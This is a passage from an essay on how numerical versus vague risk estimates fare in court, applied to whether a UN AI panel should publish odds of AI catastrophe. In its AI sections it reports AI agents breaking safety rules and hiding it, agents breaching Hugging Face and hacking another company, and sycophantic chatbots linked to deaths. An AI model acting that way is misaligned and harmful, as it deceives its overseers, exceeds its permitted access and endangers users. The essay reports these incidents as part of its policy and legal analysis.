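Suppose the inspector publishes the 2 percent estimate and the dam fails. One failure cannot prove the estimate wrong, because about one in fifty dams with that estimate can be expected to fail. But it is some evidence against the inspector, because a failure would have been ten times as likely if the true chance had been 20 percent.

A longer record gives a much better test. If an agency estimates a 2 percent chance of failure in a given year for each of fifty unconnected dams, the chance that at least one fails that year is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. The chance that four or more fail is under 2 percent. One failure would be unremarkable, but four would suggest that the agency had been underestimating the danger. A record of numerical estimates can therefore be used to defend a careful agency or as evidence against a careless one, while an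 agency that only ever writes "cannot be excluded" can never be shown to be wrong.

Vague wording can also be risky in court. The L'Aquila experts called a strong shock "improbable", a word that fits both a 1 percent chance and a one-in-a-million chance, so the prosecution could present it as reassurance. Readers misjudge such words even when a panel defines them. In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that people reading IPCC sentences took "very likely", which the IPCC defines as at least 90 percent, to mean a much lower probability. *Risk communication, Anglo-Saxon lessons*, published by Science in the net, quotes the statistician David Spiegelhalter as saying that scientists needed to choose their words "incredibly carefully" in public and that this had not been done well in L'Aquila.

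Stating a risk as a number has its own disadvantages. A lawyer can quote the number without its time period or caveats, much as the L'Aquila trial judge used Boschi's long-term forecast, and the number helps to prove that the harm was foreseeable.

In the cases so far, however, numerical risk estimates have mostly caused legal trouble for the people who received them. Three TEPCO executives went on trial over the Japanese tsunami forecast, but nobody charged the seismologists who produced it. Boschi is the clearest exception. He was tried after writing a forecast and later advising on the same danger, but the appeal court cleared him. Mock jurors punished companies for analysing a risk, but those companies had also chosen not to reduce it.

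Stating a numerical probability probably carries the least legal risk for an expert who only assesses the danger, provided the expert also publishes the method, the period covered and the range of uncertainty. It is riskier for an agency that must both estimate the danger and order evacuations, because relatives of the dead will ask why a 2 percent chance was not enough to order one. The agency could protect itself by announcing in advance the probability at which it will act, though it would then have to defend that threshold.

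Scientists can be defensive even when they give a precise number. In Maffini's example, they believe that a risk lies between zero and 40 percent but report only the 40, which is more precise than the evidence allows and less honest than the full range.

### Other explanations for vagueness

Official experts were writing vaguely long before anyone was prosecuted in L'Aquila, and some of the reasons have nothing to do with law.

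A panel that has to agree on one text will often choose words that cover all its members' views. The eight seismologists in TEPCO's 2008 survey split almost evenly among three theories, and they might have been able to agree only that a tsunami earthquake "may" occur off Fukushima. If the need for consensus causes the vagueness, members' separate estimates should be more precise than the joint text and should show the disagreement.

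Governments may also weaken a text for political reasons. In 1990, for example, American delegates wanted the IPCC to stress the uncertainties. In such cases the scientists' draft should be clearer than the version governments approved.

Thin evidence justifies giving a wide range more than it justifies giving none. Marzocchi and Montanari (2026) attribute the unavoidable uncertainty in natural hazards to the complexity of open systems and to limited knowledge, which is why forecasters commonly work with probabilities. An expert who thinks the chance lies between 0.1 and 10 percent can say so. But if experts have no defensible way to produce even a rough range, giving a number would make a guess look like a measurement.

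Of the other explanations for vague risk statements, fear of misinterpretation is the hardest to separate from fear of liability. Officials with either fear would give probabilities to professionals and simple advice to the public. Italy's weekly earthquake forecasts fit either explanation. The best evidence would be records of the discussions in which officials decided what to publish. The records for the Japanese tsunami assessment show that Cabinet Office officials were worried about spending on defences, a motive an outsider could easily have mistaken for fear of being sued.

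## What would follow if an AI panel published odds of catastrophe

### What the panels have written so far

Neither of the two main international AI panels has given a probability of catastrophe, though both publish forecasts on other subjects. The UN panel's preliminary report, issued in July 2026, included experts' median forecast that American productivity would grow about 1.2 percent a year around 2030, or up to 2 percent if AI advances rapidly. On catastrophe, the panel wrote only that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It listed non-state groups' use of AI to make biological weapons among the subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions.

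The panel added a disclaimer that its members "serve in their personal capacities", that the text reflects "a broad consensus", that nobody expects a member "to endorse every single point", and that the report "does not represent the views of the United Nations".

Most governments supported the panel itself. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed its 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay and the United States against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the UN's meeting summary. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The UN (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

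The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also gave odds on some questions and not on others. It printed forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two: 20 percent among AI forecasting experts and 8 percent among skilled general forecasters. It defined loss of control as a situation where regaining control of an AI system is extremely costly or impossible, and reported that expert opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly". It cautioned that including a risk does not imply that it is likely. The disclaimer distances the chair, Yoshua Bengio, from the report's views but gives him "ultimate responsibility" for it. A claimant looking for someone to sue would notice that phrase, since Bengio has no UN immunity for this report.

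### Notice without a number

On 1 July 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told reporters that the panel's report was going to every government that morning. "We can no longer say we did not know," he said, according to the UN's *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). The remark binds no government, but a government that received the report on a known date can hardly claim later that it did not know what the report said.

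Governments had notice of the risk before the panel published its odds. At the 2023 AI summit in Britain, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Those words are better evidence against a signatory than anything the panel wrote, because the governments adopted them themselves. The International Court of Justice requires some diligence from a state once there are plausible indications of a potential risk, and the 2023 declaration probably meets that test.

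Companies should worry more about a passage on a smaller harm than about published odds of catastrophe. The panel linked sycophantic AI behaviour, in which a chatbot reinforces users' beliefs whether or not they are true, to severe mental health incidents "including documented deaths". UN News' *‘The science is here’* listed this among the panel's main warnings. The passage identifies a type of product, a fault in its behaviour and an injury, so it would help a bereaved family's lawsuit far more than a probability of catastrophe would. In discussing persuasive AI, the panel also described design and deployment decisions as the primary drivers of harm, which suits a claim of defective design. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, agreed with that statement but objected that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it.

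The panel's passage on deaths draws partly on lawsuits in which families allege that chatbots contributed to suicides, and on a mother's testimony to Congress. A claimant who cited the report as proof that chatbots cause suicide would therefore be relying partly on other claimants' allegations. The report is good evidence that companies had a warning from July 2026 onwards, but poor evidence of causation.

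In September the panel published a brief on the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel concluded that agents trained in the usual way can end up with goals nobody gave them, and may deliberately break safety rules and hide it. If another company's agent breaks into a network next year, the victim can cite this brief to show that the company should have foreseen the break-in, which would be more useful in that case than any estimate of the odds of catastrophe.

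### A figure of 1 to 5 percent

Suppose that in 2027 the UN panel puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1 to 5 percent, and defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a million people. If the risk were the same every year, the annual chance would be between about one in 2,300 and one in 450. The upper end is slightly higher than the annual chance the Japanese committee gave for a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima.

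The death toll in the definition matters as much as the percentage. If the event killed exactly a million of the world's eight billion people, the average person's chance of dying in it by 2050 would be between one in 800,000 and one in 160,000. If the panel had defined a catastrophe as human extinction, the same percentages would put everyone's chance between one in 100 and one in 20. The American justices in the benzene case thought a reasonable person might well find a one-in-a-thousand risk of death significant. The individual risk is below that figure in the first case and above it in the second.

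The phrase "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" can show that a government had reason to look into the danger. But it gives no date, death toll or probability, so a judge can't use it to calculate how much precaution the danger justified.

The table gives rough odds for the lawsuits that might follow the panel's published figure, assuming no catastrophe has happened yet. These odds are guesses based on the cases in earlier sections.

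| Defendant | Claim and court | Chance that someone brings it within ten years | Chance that the figure then wins the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel members | Defamation suit or demand for documents, in a national court | 1 in 5 | 1 in 50 |
| The UN | Suit for damages, in a federal court in New York | 1 in 20 | Under 1 in 1,000 |
| Member states | Human rights suit over weak regulation, in a national court or Strasbourg | 3 in 4 | 1 in 10 |
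| Developers | Negligence or consumer protection suit, in an American state court | 19 in 20 | 1 in 20 |

#### Panel members

A developer whose shares fell after the panel published its odds might sue a panel member for defamation. The developer's strongest argument would be that everyone knows which companies the panel meant, since the panel wrote that only a handful of actors have trained the most advanced models. The main obstacle is immunity, because the preliminary report records that the UN has designated the members as experts on mission, and a court could not easily doubt that status. Even without immunity, the company would have to show that a forecast for a whole industry was a false statement about one firm.

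A request for a member's emails is more likely to succeed. If the member teaches at an American state university, the company can send a public-records request to the university, which has no UN immunity of its own. The UN could argue that the 1946 convention protects its experts' papers wherever they are kept, but that argument seems untested.

After a catastrophe, families might accuse the panel members of having understated the danger, as in L'Aquila. They would have to argue that a 1 to 5 percent chance of a million deaths was a reassurance, which is much harder than arguing that "there is no danger" was one. A more realistic worry is that a hostile government would punish members without going to court. The United States, which voted against the panel, has already punished Francesca Albanese this way.

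#### The UN

Survivors of a catastrophe might sue the UN, arguing that it gave authority to a figure that was far too low. The disclaimer would not fully protect the UN, because it appointed the panel, launched the report and sent it to every government. But the UN's immunity would defeat the suit, as it did in a case over the cholera epidemic that UN peacekeepers brought to Haiti. The epidemic killed about 10,000 people, and in 2016 a federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of the case.

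#### Member states

The figure would probably have its greatest legal effect on governments. A campaign group could ask a Dutch court to order stricter regulation of AI, or go to the European Court of Human Rights after losing at home. The group's strongest argument would come from *KlimaSeniorinnen*, in which the European Court required Switzerland to quantify its climate policy. A government that has been officially told the risk is up to 5 percent, and has no plan to reduce it, is in much the same position as one with no carbon budget.

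Governments have not endorsed the AI panel's findings as they have the IPCC's, because the AI panel had full discretion over its text. The 117 governments voted only to appoint its members, so any of them could dispute the published odds in court. There is also no agreed way to measure precaution against AI risk. A judge can order a 25 percent cut in emissions, but nobody knows how much AI regulation would reduce the odds of catastrophe from 5 percent to 1 percent. A court could more easily order a government to assess the risk and publish a plan.

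Individual claimants would also have to show that the risk affected them personally to a sufficient degree. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* the court rejected the complaints of four women who had not shown this for climate change, and let only their association proceed. Someone whose risk is one in 160,000 would struggle to show it.

The United States and China have the most control over the danger, since their companies develop almost all the leading models, according to the panel. They are also the hardest governments to sue, because neither accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction. The General Assembly could instead ask the court for an advisory opinion, as it did on climate change. The judges would probably combine probability with severity, as the law of the sea tribunal did, and the panel's figures imply an expected toll of at least 10,000 to 50,000 deaths. That would support a demanding standard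 of care, although the opinion would not bind either country.

#### Developers

Lawyers would quote the figure in almost every suit against an AI company, but it would usually have little effect because it would cover every developer in the world and every way that AI might kill a million people. If five companies shared the risk equally, each would account for between 0.2 and 1 percent by 2050, and any single model for much less. A family suing over one suicide would also face the objection that the figure concerns a different kind of harm, as Florida does over Sam Altman's remark about the end of the world.

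The figure would matter more in disputes about what companies tell the public. After the UN panel published odds of a million deaths, a developer covered by California's SB 53 could hardly call a catastrophic risk unforeseeable. If the developer's published assessment rated the risk as negligible, the state's attorney general and investors could ask why its conclusion was so different. In *Omnicare*, the Supreme Court wrote that a company may mislead investors by calling its conduct lawful when it knows that the federal government disagrees. A company that called the risk negligible without mentioning the panel's figure would be in a similar position.

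Companies would attack the panel's independence. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported links between the panel and funders of OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer could cite these links as evidence of bias when asking an American judge to exclude the report, and claimants could cite them to argue that the published odds were too low. One panel member, Joëlle Barral, works at Google DeepMind, but she serves in a personal capacity, so her membership alone would not let claimants treat the odds as Google's own admission. Defence lawyers could also quote the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026), which reported that the panel had warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric.

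After a catastrophe, a developer could not deny that the harm was foreseeable by arguing that the published odds were too general. That denial would have little chance of success even without the odds, given what the panels and companies have already published. The court would focus on which model was responsible and which precautions would have worked.

### Arguments for and against publishing

Fear of lawsuits is a weak reason for the UN panel to stay silent, because few scientists have better legal protection. The *International AI Safety Report* has a stronger reason, because its authors have no immunity. The need for 40 people to agree is likely to lower a UN figure more than fear would. At the launch, the panel's other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to a UN transcript, and said the members had to build towards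 the centre. If the panel negotiated a probability in the same way, the result would be a minimum, and defendants would present it to juries as the best estimate.

Publishing odds could also turn governments against the panel. Governments cannot edit its text, but the General Assembly appoints its members, whose terms end in February 2029. The panel also depends on donors, which for the preliminary report were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of developing countries, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies rest on a "fragile equilibrium" between scientific independence and political legitimacy. Bengio told the launch press conference that the panel avoids policy recommendations because they would politicise its work. A probability is not a recommendation, but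 a government that had just lost a lawsuit over one might object to it as strongly. It is uncertain how much weight this risk deserves, since the history of the IPCC offers no clear example of a government opposing a sentence because of litigation.

The most serious legal objection is that companies and governments would read a low figure as official reassurance. A developer could tell a jury that the UN's own scientists thought there was at least a 95 percent chance of no catastrophe. Existing statements already carry some of this risk. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems "lack the capabilities" to pose loss of control risks, and five months later an OpenAI model spent several days hacking another company. The statement was not necessarily wrong, because people did regain control, but a defence lawyer could use it to argue that nobody expected the attack. In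 its September brief, the UN panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems would stay controllable. The panel could attach the same caveat to any odds it published.

Plaintiffs would quote the 5 percent figure and leave out the 1 percent. That is a smaller problem, because the defense can read the rest of the sentence to the jury.

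The best legal argument for publishing is that it creates a dated record of what experts believed. Japanese courts could examine what TEPCO should have foreseen because a public document from July 2002 set out what the experts thought and how sure they were. Without such a record, judges have to reconstruct what experts knew from memories and emails after the outcome is clear. A dated estimate would also protect a careful company or government, which could show that its precautions matched the danger as scientists then understood it. On legal grounds alone, this benefit seems to outweigh the drawbacks if the panel drafts the estimate well.

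### Drafting the estimate

Publishing a range is more honest than publishing a single figure, but readers need to know what the range measures. If a panel publishes a range of 1 to 5 percent that covers the middle half of experts' answers, then half the experts gave an answer outside it. If the range is the panel's own margin of error, a cross-examiner will ask how the panel calculated it.

Attributing the estimate to surveyed experts would make it easier to defend. "The median expert answered 3 percent" is a statement about a survey, which anyone can check. American judges would also find it easier to admit as a factual finding than a prediction about 2050. The survey would prove only what experts believed, but that is enough to show notice. Both panels already publish surveyed estimates on other subjects. The panel should keep the respondents anonymous, because outsiders who fill in a questionnaire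 probably do not share the members' immunity.

Conditional probabilities would have the strongest legal effect. Suppose the panel wrote that the chance was 3 percent with current safeguards and 0.5 percent with a specified set of stronger ones. If a catastrophe then happened under the current safeguards, the chance that the stronger ones would have prevented it would be

(3 − 0.5) / 3

or about 83 percent. That is the same calculation as for relative risk, and the result is well above the civil standard of proof. The panel would have supplied the evidence on causation that claimants in earlier disasters usually lacked. It would also have come very close to recommending the safeguards, which its mandate does not allow.

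The event needs a precise definition, and the two panels already define "loss of control" differently, even though Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Bengio and colleagues use the term to mean that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The UN panel's September brief uses it for any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The July hacking does not fit the first definition but arguably fits the second, so a probability of "loss of control" could mean two very different things in court. A death toll is clearer, though the panel would still have to decide whether a pandemic counts as an AI catastrophe if the people who made the pathogen had some help from a chatbot. The panel should also explicitly exclude military AI, because it is outside the panel's mandate and a claimant could argue that members who covered it had lost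 their immunity.

An expiry date would stop lawyers from presenting a 2027 estimate as current science in 2040. The L'Aquila trial judge relied on a forecast that was 14 years old when the earthquake struck. The UN panel will report every year, so it could state that each estimate lapses when the next one appears. A company that read an estimate before it lapsed would still have had notice of the risk.

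In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), a bank that gave a careless credit reference escaped liability because it had stated that it gave the reference "without responsibility". A similar statement would help a panel member show that they had not promised anything to the public, but it would not stop a claimant from using the report against a developer. The present disclaimer could also weaken any odds the panel published, since a cross-examiner could point out that any particular member might reject them. The panel could avoid this by stating how many members thought the figure too low or too high. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) describes procedures for the other report that already allow authors to record dissent, and in February the British delegate urged the UN panel to publish its own rules for handling disagreement.

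An estimate that combined most of these choices might read: "Half of the 300 specialists we surveyed in 2027 put the chance that non-military AI will cause an event killing at least a million people by 2050 at between 1 and 5 percent. Nine of our 40 members consider this too low and six too high. We will replace this estimate in 2028."

An explicit grant of immunity would add little for the UN panel's members, but it could matter to outside consultants and to the *International AI Safety Report*'s contributors. Britain could protect those contributors by statute, but a British statute would not stop a suit in California. Stopping one would require a treaty among the countries behind the report, or a separate law in each. A safe harbour for estimates made in good faith would be easier to justify than full immunity, because people could still sue an author who knowingly published a false figure.
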